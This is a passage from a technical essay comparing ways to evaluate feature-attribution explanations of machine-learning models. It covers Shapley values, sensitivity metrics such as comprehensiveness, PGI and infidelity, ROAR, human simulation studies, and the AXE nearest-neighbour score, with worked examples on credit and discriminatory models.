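The comparison can still be useful, because researchers can test an explainer on models whose workings they know and then apply it to models whose workings they don't. Engineers similarly test a cheap thermometer against an accurate one in a laboratory, then use it where the accurate one is impractical. The paradox rules out a ground truth for the model that someone wants explained, unless the explainer is only a faster approximation of a slow but feasible calculation. For example, researchers can check KernelSHAP's estimates against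 exact SHAP values when there are few features.

The thermometer comparison depends on the instrument working the same way outside the laboratory. Haufe and colleagues accept that synthetic benchmarks cannot cover every realistic setting and so give only partial validation. They consider these benchmarks most useful for finding failures. One clear failure on a simple model shows that an explainer is not generally reliable, but no number of successes shows how it will behave on a large network.

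### Several correct explanations

Even complete knowledge of the model may not yield a single reference explanation. Suppose a model outputs 1 if *x*₁ or *x*₂ is true and 0 otherwise, and both are true. The calculation of Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantities that SHAP estimates, starts with both features set to false and changes them to true one at a time. Whichever feature changes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is therefore 0.5.

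Another kind of explanation is a minimal sufficient subset, a set of features that produces the same prediction on its own and contains no smaller set that does. This input has two, {*x*₁} and {*x*₂}. An explainer that returns either subset is correct, and so is one that returns (0.5, 0.5). The reference of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues would be (0, 0), because removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1.

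Camburu found the same ambiguity in a simple model of film reviews. The model scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. One review contains both "nice" and "very good", so it scores 0.9.

| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient subset? |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | Yes |
| nice | 0.367 | No |
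| very | 0.116 | Yes |

The model never gets as far as checking for "nice", so it seems right to leave the word out. But Shapley values take into account that "nice" would keep the score at 0.7 if "good" were missing. If a scorer used the Shapley values as the reference with *k* = 2, an explainer that correctly returned the minimal sufficient subset would have a feature agreement of only 1/2.

According to Camburu, researchers had compared the two kinds of explainer on synthetic datasets without mentioning that the explainers have different aims. Both kinds of explanation happened to agree on those datasets, so the scores were valid, but the comparisons encouraged the idea that a prediction always has one true explanation. Camburu considers the choice between the two kinds subjective and recommends that researchers state what each new explainer is meant to find. A scorer could also compare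 an explanation with a set of references and use the closest one, so either answer to the "or" example would count as correct.

Sometimes neither kind of explanation is enough. Camburu describes a model that adds up the opinions in a beer review. The review praises the appearance and smell but criticises the taste. The good smell and bad taste cancel out, so the minimal sufficient subset contains only the appearance. The Shapley values include all three opinions but make taste look much less important than the others, although the model treats them all equally.

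The "or" model also has a counterpart that outputs 1 only if both features are true. The table compares explanations of the two models when both features are true.

| Explanation | *x*₁ or *x*₂ | *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Minimal sufficient subsets | {*x*₁} and {*x*₂} | {*x*₁, *x*₂} |
| Drop in output when each feature is removed | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

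Suppose that in the real data the two features are always both true or both false. The models then make the same predictions on every case and are equally accurate, but one needs both features and the other needs only one. Shapley values give them the same explanation, so a reference made of exact Shapley values would hide this difference, even though it depends on both the model and the input. The other two kinds of explanation reveal the difference, but calculating them requires running the models on an input that never occurs in the data, with one feature true and the other false.

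## Can the model's response to altered inputs replace the reference?

The main established alternative to a reference explanation is to run the model on altered inputs. If an explanation attributes a loan decision to income, a scorer can change only the income and measure how much the output changes. These scores are called sensitivity metrics. They require only the model, the input and the explanation, so nobody has to know the correct explanation beforehand.

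### Five sensitivity metrics

Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the class it predicts on input *x*, such as the probability of that class. Let *R* be the features an explanation names, usually the *k* with the largest importance. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two metrics for text in 2020 that remove features outright. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the named features go, and sufficiency is the drop when only the named features stay:

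comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

The two sensitivity metrics in OpenXAI add a little Gaussian noise to features instead of removing them. Agarwal and colleagues define the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) as

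PGI = E |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)|, with noise on the features in *R*

PGU = E |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)|, with noise on all the other features,

where *x*′ is the noisy input and E stands for the average over many random draws. High PGI and low PGU count as good. OpenXAI repeats the calculation for every *k* and reports the area under the resulting curve.

These four metrics use the explanation only to decide which features to alter. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses its numbers as a forecast. If the scorer subtracts *I* from the input, the explanation *e* predicts that the output will fall by *e*·*I*, the sum of each importance multiplied by the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast, so lower is better:

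infidelity = E [(*e*·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²].

For example, the model *s*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ gives the input (1, 1) a score of 0.8. Removing a feature sets it to 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, *k* is 1, and infidelity is computed by removing one feature chosen at random.

| Metric | Better if | Score of (0.5, 0.2) | Score of (0.2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | High | 0.5 | 0.2 |
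| Sufficiency | Low | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| PGI | High | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| PGU | Low | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Infidelity | Low | 0 | 0.09 |

The explanation that matches the weights scores better on all five metrics. Swapping the weights gives the model 0.1 + 0.2*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, which still outputs 0.8 for this input, and the two columns of results swap too. The objection to a fixed reference depended on the score's formula not including the model. Every formula here includes the model's output, so the objection doesn't apply.

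The same is true of Models A and B. Suppose both features are positive and removing a feature means reversing its sign. Reversing the first feature changes A's prediction from 1 to 0 and leaves B's at 1. An explanation that names the first feature therefore has a comprehensiveness of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the bank can see from the scores that the explanation fits only A.

However, long lists of features have an unfair advantage. An explanation that names both features in the numerical example has a comprehensiveness of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0, which is better than either explanation in the table. Evaluators therefore have to fix the number of features or average the scores over several list lengths.

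Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found a similar problem with graph networks. They proved that common metrics for whether an explanation's edges are necessary do not depend on how many irrelevant edges it also contains. In one experiment, explanations made of the top 30% of edges scored 18 on such a metric, and those made of the top 90% scored 21. When the researchers deleted a fixed number of edges from every explanation, the short explanations scored 54 and the long ones 34.

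### The explainer that wins by definition

Rawal and colleagues object that a sensitivity metric can simply encode a preference for one explainer. Their argument has four steps:

1. Choose a neighbourhood *N* of artificial inputs around *x*.
2. Treat the explanation as a linear forecast, so that it predicts an output of *m*(*x*) + *e*·(*n* − *x*) at each input *n* in *N*.
3. Choose a function *F* that measures the gap between forecast and output, and score the explanation by the total gap, loss(*e*) = Σ *F*(*m*(*n*), *m*(*x*) + *e*·(*n* − *x*)), summed over *N*.
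4. Define a new explainer that returns whichever *e* makes this loss smallest. It comes first on the metric by definition, for every model.

The explainer that scores best is often one that already exists. If the gaps are squared and the neighbourhood is made by adding Gaussian noise to the input, it is LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero. If the neighbourhood consists of suitably weighted copies of the input with some features replaced by their averages, it is SHAP.

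A model with a single feature shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose *m*(*x*) = *x*³, the input is 1, and the feature's average is 0. For squared gaps and noise with variance σ², the best slope is 3 + 3σ².

| Neighbourhood | Best explanation | Corresponding explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 | 6 | LIME |
| Gaussian noise shrinking to zero | 3 | Gradients |
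| The feature's average | 1 | SHAP |

Each of the three explanations is perfect by one version of the metric and wrong by the other two, so LIME wins only when the scorer chooses wide Gaussian noise.

The argument applies fully to infidelity, which is this loss with squared gaps. Rawal and colleagues also apply it to PGI, which they describe as the same loss with absolute gaps. That fits less well, because in OpenXAI's formula the explanation makes no forecast and only determines which features receive noise. But PGI has a built-in winner too. When the noise has a small standard deviation σ, the change in output is roughly the sum of each slope *g*ⱼ times the noise on that feature, which gives

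PGI ≈ σ √(2/π) √(Σ *g*ⱼ²), summed over the features in *R*.

This is largest when *R* contains the features with the steepest slopes, so a gradient explainer should come first.

### Solving a metric directly

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used the same observation to build a working explainer. They call an explanation a solution to a metric if no other explanation of that prediction scores higher. Some familiar explainers already produce solutions. Occlusion, for example, sets a word's importance to the change in output when that word alone is missing, so it scores perfectly on any metric that checks whether importance ranks words in the same order as those changes.

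Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to solve. Zhou and Shah average both scores over every possible number of words, so only the order in which words are removed or restored matters. The film reviews in their experiment averaged 19 words, and 19 words can be ordered in about 10¹⁷ ways. Zhou and Shah therefore used beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the 100 most promising partial orders at each step.

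| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took 4.4 seconds, slightly less than LIME took. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts these metrics as measures of quality would use a different explainer.

One possible answer is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when people optimise for it. The paper tested this and found little sign of it. The search also did best on a metric it had not optimised, the share of words that must be removed before the prediction flips, with 25% against 28% for LIME.

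The search's results were less consistent when the researchers planted words that a retrained model had to use. When a planted sentence marked only one of the two classes, the search found 92% of the planted words and LIME found 84%. When planted sentences marked both classes, the search found 67% and LIME found 72%.

Zhou and Shah point out that the planted-word test is the only one of theirs that an explainer can't solve, because the scorer has information the explainer lacks. Tests of a model's predictions work the same way, since the model isn't given the right answers. A sensitivity metric has no hidden answer, so an explainer can calculate everything the scorer can. Having a hidden answer is an advantage of ground truth, and Rawal and colleagues give it no weight.

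Conversely, distance from any explainer's output can serve as a metric. The explanation that scores best on any sensitivity metric is, in effect, that metric's reference. This reference is better than a box drawn by an annotator because it changes with the model and the input, but someone still has to choose it.

### How random explanations score

Any metric should at least distinguish a real explainer from one that assigns importance at random. Rawal and colleagues ran the OpenXAI benchmark on four datasets and report that PGI and PGU ranked the random explainer "particularly well". Agarwal and colleagues' results for logistic regressions are more favourable to the metrics.

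| Explainer | PGI, home-equity credit | PGU, home-equity credit | PGI, income | PGU, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.130 |

Random importance comes last in every column, although it is close to SHAP on the credit data. It also came last in Zhou and Shah's experiment, by a wide margin. So the claim that sensitivity metrics can't detect a random explainer is too general.

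In the rest of the table, gradients and LIME lead and SHAP trails, much as they did when OpenXAI compared explanations with the coefficients. PGI and PGU favour explanations that report slopes, as the approximation for small noise predicts. Replacing the coefficients with these sensitivity metrics has therefore not removed that preference.

Some sensitivity metrics fail the check. Zhou and Shah tested one that restores the words of a review from least to most important and measures how steadily the prediction rises. The random explainer had the best score, 0.60 against 0.34 for LIME. A plausible reason is that with a good explanation, the influential words are restored last, so the prediction barely moves for most of the sequence and its small fluctuations dominate the ranking.

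### Inputs that never occur

Rawal and colleagues attribute the problem with PGI to the width of the noise. In their example, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts 1 when the first feature is positive. At the input (2, 2), an explanation that names the second feature always has a PGI of 0. An explanation that names the first feature should score higher, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the input across the boundary only about once in 30,000 draws, so the PGI is practically 0 here too. With a standard deviation of 2, the input crosses in 16% of draws, but many of the altered inputs then fall between or beyond the clusters, where there are few real cases.

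A scorer would need some idea of the right explanation beforehand to choose a good width. The example is more extreme than OpenXAI's usual practice, though, because the model in it outputs only 0 or 1. A predicted probability can change under small noise even when the predicted class stays the same.

Removing features raises the same worry more strongly. Zhou and Shah delete words from the sentence and accept that the remaining fragments may be unlike anything in the training data. Rawal and colleagues also found that PGI and PGU often gave misleading results for discriminatory models disguised by their behaviour on artificial inputs. They regard any dependence on such inputs as a fault, but the outputs of Models A and B differ only on the 20 mixed cases.

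Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to get around this problem. They replace the features that an explainer ranks highest with an uninformative value throughout the training and test data, train a new model on the altered data, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new model has seen such inputs in training, a fall in accuracy can't be due to their being unfamiliar.

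The drawback is that ROAR evaluates the new model instead of the one that needed explaining. Suppose an explainer correctly identifies the first feature as the one Model A uses. When that feature is removed, the new model learns to use the second and still gets 990 of the 1,000 cases right. The correct explanation therefore scores as if it had identified a useless feature, and so does an incorrect explanation that identifies the second feature.

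The original model affects a ROAR score only through the explanations. If an explainer returned the same explanations for A and for B, the altered data, the new model and the score would all be the same. ROAR therefore has the main weakness of an input-only reference: an explainer could do well by naming whatever is most informative about the answer, without running the model. ROAR is better suited to finding which features in the data are needed to predict the answer.

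### Three metrics, three winners

Sensitivity metrics can contradict one another even when there is no random noise and full agreement on how to remove a feature. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four features, all equal to 1 in the case being explained. Removing a feature sets it to 0, and the model gives the intact input a score of 20. Dividing all the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, while the other two metrics use the top two features.

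| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric, and any two metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. This happens because the features interact. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, exactly as the first explanation predicts. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, because either can largely make up for the loss of the other. Keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, which is higher than keeping either of the other two pairs.

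Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices that the demand for faithfulness leaves open: the comparisons (which altered inputs to use), the assessment (whether a large drop, a small change or an accurate forecast counts in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (usually an average, sometimes a correlation). They rewrite eight published metrics in these terms and recover the ranking each one gives. They conclude that the metrics measure different quantities, so better estimates would not make them agree. The metrics differ because the same explanation can be read as making different claims. A list of two features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and a list of numbers can be a ranking or a forecast.

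The choice of altered inputs can itself change an explanation's score. Azzolin and colleagues compared the explanations from two graph networks, LECI and GSAT, by whether the rest of the graph could change without affecting the prediction. When the changes included swapping in parts of other graphs, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When the researchers only deleted edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that the ranking reverses. The researchers also proved a more worrying result, that for some models and graphs, changing the permitted alterations can move an explanation's score across the whole scale.

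### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether a practical setting can settle the three choices. Their example is credit refusals, for which American lenders must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the rules do not prescribe a method for selecting them.

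Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log odds of default among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons for the decision.

The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should show the applicant where the application fell short. Both purposes favour a reference profile that only just qualifies. One of the regulators' examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a profile, but its worked example uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

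The setting does not determine how to treat factors that interact. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together add 4 to the log odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice that lists two reasons would give late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

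The same conflict arises if we score two possible notices with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, though the paper does not do this. The applicant's log odds are 9.5 above the reference profile's. To remove a factor, we set it to its value in the reference profile.

| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
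| Late payments and utilisation | 7 | 6.5 |

Comprehensiveness gives a higher score to the notice that would help the applicant most, while sufficiency gives a higher score to the one the bank's method would send. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always work either. As with the "or" model, it would miss a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad.

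Anyone who wants one correct score therefore has to decide first what the explanation is supposed to mean. Comprehensiveness tests the claim that "correcting these factors would have lowered the risk score most", while sufficiency tests the claim that "these factors alone account for most of the risk score". Averaging the two would hide the conflict between them. Lenders also have an interest in the choice. Azzolin and colleagues warn that whoever certifies an explanation could pick the settings that make it look most faithful, so the settings and the reasons for them need to be published with the score.

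The bank choosing between Models A and B has an easier task, because it wants to know whether decisions depend on sex. It can change the recorded sex on each application and count how many decisions change. It would still have to justify using applications that label a woman's record as male, or a man's as female, when few or no real applicants look like that.

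## Can the power to predict the model's output replace the reference?

Sensitivity metrics need no reference explanation, but they require running the model on inputs that may never occur. Another approach uses only real inputs to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. For example, a doctor who learns that a model relies on glucose should become better at guessing its diagnosis for the next patient. Researchers first ran this test with people, and Rawal and colleagues then replaced the people with a simple algorithm, AXE.

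### Can people predict the model?

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of this in 2017. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they edit an input to change the model's output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran versions of both tests with 32 students and five kinds of explanation. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the new cases again. The new cases came without explanations, because an explanation can reveal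 the answer. LIME's explanations, for instance, included the model's predicted probability. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students could not succeed by working out the right answer themselves. In the counterfactual test, students made predictions instead of edits. They saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

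LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Explanations that compared the input with a similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points, from about 63%. Only these two of the 20 comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one, so the evidence is weak. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how convincing they are.

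In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that students who always predict first without explanations and then with them may improve through practice. They assigned each of their 1,150 online participants to only one condition. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's predictions, and in most conditions a heat map for each, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heat maps. A control group got heat maps that had nothing to do with the model.

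The usefulness score divides participants' accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no heat maps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves of two plant families | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
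| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background. After three sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM's heat maps predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. No explainer helped people predict the output for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the network's output but not which features it detected there, which is little use when two species have similar ears and snouts.

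They also compared usefulness with a common sensitivity metric, which deletes the most important pixels and measures the drop in the output. The two were at best weakly related, and the relation may have been negative. So an explanation can score well on a sensitivity metric without helping anyone predict the model's output.

### How AXE works

Rawal and colleagues cite these studies as the inspiration for AXE. It replaces the human participant with a nearest-neighbour predictor, which guesses the output for one case from the outputs for similar cases. For each case *x* in the dataset, the algorithm does the following:

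1. It takes the *n* features with the largest numbers in the explanation of *x*, ignoring signs.
2. It finds the *k* real cases closest to *x* on those features alone.
3. It predicts the model's output for *x* from the model's outputs for those *k* cases.
4. It counts a success if this prediction equals *m*(*x*).

The AXE score is the share of successes. It doesn't depend on the task's correct answers, so an explanation of an inaccurate model can still score 1.

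The published steps do not remove *x* from the dataset before searching for neighbours. With *k* = 1, the nearest neighbour would then be *x* itself and almost every explanation would score 1, so the calculations below leave *x* out.

Each case needs its own predictor because explanations differ between cases. SHAP might name glucose for one patient and age for another. A single predictor for the whole dataset would have to use the same columns for both, so its accuracy would measure how well those columns predict the output, not how good the explanations are. AXE satisfies local contextualization by matching the predictor to each case's explanation. The extra computation is modest because cases with the same top features can share a predictor, and eight features allow only 70 different sets of four.

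The score depends on *n*, and when *n* equals the total number of features, every explanation gets the same score. Rawal and colleagues therefore often repeat the calculation for every *n* and report the area under the resulting curve, which depends on the full order of the features.

The four-cluster example shows why nearest neighbours are a reasonable choice. The data have one cluster for each combination of signs of the two features, and the model predicts 1 when the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. For the case (2, 2), the nearest cases on the first feature come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always predicts 1, so an explanation that names the first feature scores close to 1.0. The nearest cases on the second feature come from the two upper clusters, where half the predictions are 1, so an explanation that names the second feature scores about 0.5. Rawal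 and colleagues found this gap for every *k* up to 10,000, whereas PGI depended on the width of the noise.

A useless feature scores 0.5 only when the predictions are evenly split. If a model predicts 0 for 90% of cases, most neighbours on any irrelevant feature will also have a prediction of 0, so an explanation that picks that feature scores about 0.9. An AXE score therefore means little without the score for always guessing the more common prediction.

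Rawal and colleagues also scored the four conflicting explanations of the diabetes prediction, using the top four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. All four scores are multiples of one fifth, so each is probably the share of the five neighbours that the network had also classed as diabetic. A difference of 0.2 would then mean a difference of one patient, and a majority vote among the neighbours would recover the prediction for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME.

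The result does not help the doctor decide whether body mass index counted for or against diabetes, the contradiction that mattered most to her. AXE ignores signs, so reversing every sign in SHAP's explanation would leave its score at 1.0.

### Order without magnitude

AXE also discards magnitudes, which Rawal and colleagues criticised the agreement metrics for doing. The four linear models from their example show how much this matters. The table gives AXE scores for *n* = 1, which were calculated for this comparison and don't come from their papers. The calculation assumes that the classifiers predict 1 when the weighted sum is positive, that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that AXE uses many neighbours from a much larger dataset.

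| Coefficients | Score for naming the first feature | Score for naming the second |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | 0.85 | 0.65 |

With AXE, the same explanation gets a different score for each model, which the agreement metrics could not achieve. But any explanation that ranks the first feature first still gets the best score. For the model with coefficients (0.99, 0.98), an explainer could report (0.99, 0.01) and score as well as one that reported the coefficients exactly. Under the 2026 wording of model relativism, a score should promote different explanations for the models (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3). AXE does not, for the same reason the agreement metrics do not.

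### Comparison with the OpenXAI metrics

Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with the six agreement metrics, PGI and PGU on four of OpenXAI's datasets, covering credit, income and criminal justice. They scored seven explainers, one of them random, on a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. They ran AXE with 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbours, and these four versions broadly agreed with one another, while the agreement metrics often disagreed.

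Agreement between versions shows that the result doesn't depend much on *k*, but versions of a metric can agree and still all be wrong. Rawal and colleagues also standardised the scores within each metric to plot them together. Standardising hides how far apart the explainers are, because a gap of 0.001 can look as large as a gap of 0.1. Rawal and colleagues fault every earlier metric for failing to separate the random explainer reliably from the others, but don't explicitly say that AXE succeeded.

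### Models that decide by a protected attribute

The strongest result for AXE comes from ten models that decided by sex or race alone. Their designers built them so that common explainers would attribute their decisions to a harmless feature instead. The models that used German credit records favoured men, and those that used two American crime datasets favoured white people.

Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand. The correct one named the protected attribute, others named the one or two harmless features chosen to mislead, and the rest named some other feature. A metric passed if it scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. The last column is based on the published scores but uses a stricter standard, under which the correct explanation must also beat the average for the remaining features.

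| Metric | Models passed | Models passed under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the misleading ones between 0.680 and 0.765, a wide gap. PGI's seven passes overstate how well it performed. For one model of the criminal justice data, PGI scored the protected attribute at 0.006 and the remaining features at 0.067 on average.

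However, the test suits AXE very well. Each explanation named one feature and the models used one feature, so AXE only had to measure how well each column predicted the model's output by itself. A table of outputs by sex or race would have shown the same pattern without any explanation. A model that weighed sex against several other factors would be a harder test. In the linear model with coefficients (0.99, 0.98), for example, neither feature alone scores above 0.75. The experiment also did not test whether AXE can choose between the explanations that LIME and SHAP actually return for such models.

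### High scores for features the model does not use

In the forward tests with people, participants predicted the model's output on new cases without seeing explanations of those cases. AXE predicts the output for each case from that case's own explanation, so the choice of features can carry information about the answer.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly this can go wrong with explainers that train a selector and a predictor together, like the networks Camburu examined. On pictures of handwritten digits, such a pair reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel. The selector had already classified the digit from the whole picture, and it encoded the result in the position of the pixel it selected.

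Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a predictor trained separately on randomly chosen features, so it cannot learn the code. AXE has similar protection, because its neighbours are ordinary cases compared on the named columns. This protection may not be enough. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that explanations built without regard to how the model works can still score high on EVAL-X. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that attributions with less information about the model can score better on ROAR, the retraining test.

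None of these papers discusses AXE, but a short calculation shows that it has the same weakness. Suppose a model uses one feature, the dataset has ten others unrelated to it, and half of the predictions are 1. An explainer could check each unrelated feature and name one on which the neighbours give the right prediction. Each feature has a 50% chance of working, so all ten fail in only one of 1,024 cases. This explainer would score about 0.999 on AXE without ever naming the feature the model uses.

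Rawal and colleagues objected that sensitivity metrics guarantee one explainer the top score, but AXE does too. No explainer can score higher on AXE than one that searches for the feature sets whose nearest neighbours best predict the model's output.

A feature can also be essential and still predict little. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart scans might be the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray might be. In a simple version, a model uses three independent features, one of which acts as a switch. When the switch is positive, the model uses the sign of the second feature, and when it is negative, the sign of the third. With five neighbours, AXE gives a score of about 0.90 to an explanation that names the feature whose sign the model used in each case, and 0.50 to one that names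 the switch, although the switch matters in every case.

### Rebuilding the output from the numbers

A newer test, from *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026), uses more of the explanation than AXE does. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a flexible predictor can learn things the explanation does not contain, so its accuracy comes only partly from the explanation. They are discussing trained predictors, but the same problem affects the nearest neighbours in AXE, which use only a list of columns from the explanation and take everything else from the model's outputs on other cases.

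Their method predicts the model's output from the explanation's own numbers. For each feature, they average the importance it received in cases where it had similar values, to get a curve of importance against value. For a new case, they read each feature's curve at the new value and add the results to the model's average output. The score is *R*², the share of the variation in the model's output that these predictions reproduce. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output, and negative for worse ones.

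Signs and magnitudes now affect the score. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the scores fell to −0.42 and −0.22. Much of the gap between LIME and SHAP was due to scale. When they rescaled each curve to fit the model's outputs, LIME scored 0.76 and SHAP 0.82.

A control shows how much of such a score can come from the data. Selbæk and Hammer built curves directly from the model's outputs, without any explanation, and rescaled them in the same way. These curves scored 0.78. They report that the control did worse than every explanation method, but by their own numbers it did better than the rescaled LIME and only 0.04 worse than SHAP.

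They also tested whether each metric could tell an intact explanation from one damaged by shuffling. Their score, which is based on prediction on real data, was right in 97% of comparisons. Faithfulness correlation, a sensitivity metric that replaces groups of features with their averages, was right in 98%, so their score was no better at detecting damage than a good sensitivity metric. Infidelity did much worse and usually rated the shuffled explanation as better.

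### Equal scores for models that work differently

AXE calculates its score only from the dataset, the model's predictions on that dataset and the explanations. If two models make the same prediction on every case, any given explanation must therefore get the same AXE score for both. Neither paper by Rawal and colleagues draws this conclusion, but it follows from their algorithm.

Model A decides by the first feature, income, and Model B by the second, sex. The signs of the two features match in 980 of the 1,000 cases. The table gives approximate AXE scores for *n* = 1 and *k* = 5, with and without the 20 mixed cases.

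| Feature named | Model A, all cases | Model B, all cases | Model A, no mixed cases | Model B, no mixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the mixed cases, AXE scores the correct explanation higher for each model, but only by 0.02. An explanation that names income for Model B scores 0.98, which is within the range of scores for correct explanations in the test with protected attributes. Without the mixed cases, the difference disappears. The *R*² score of Selbæk and Hammer has the same limitation. An explanation of Model A scores 1.00 for Model A and 0.92 for Model B with the mixed cases, but 1.00 for both without them.

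Rawal and colleagues list AXE as satisfying model relativism. It satisfies the 2025 wording because the best explanation changes for some pairs of models, but it can't satisfy the 2026 wording for models with identical predictions. In the follow-up, Rawal and colleagues describe AXE more narrowly, as a way to distinguish models in a Rashomon set "that make different predictions".

They would probably reply that a difference that never appears on real data is not part of the model's behaviour. The test with disguised models supports this view. Those models made nearly the same predictions on real data as an openly discriminatory model, and AXE detected them because it uses only those predictions. A person who only wants to predict decisions about similar applicants also loses nothing if the explanation names the wrong column.

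This reply assumes that the dataset contains every kind of real case. If 2% of applicants have mixed signs, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. The two models would then have identical AXE scores even though they treat some real applicants differently.

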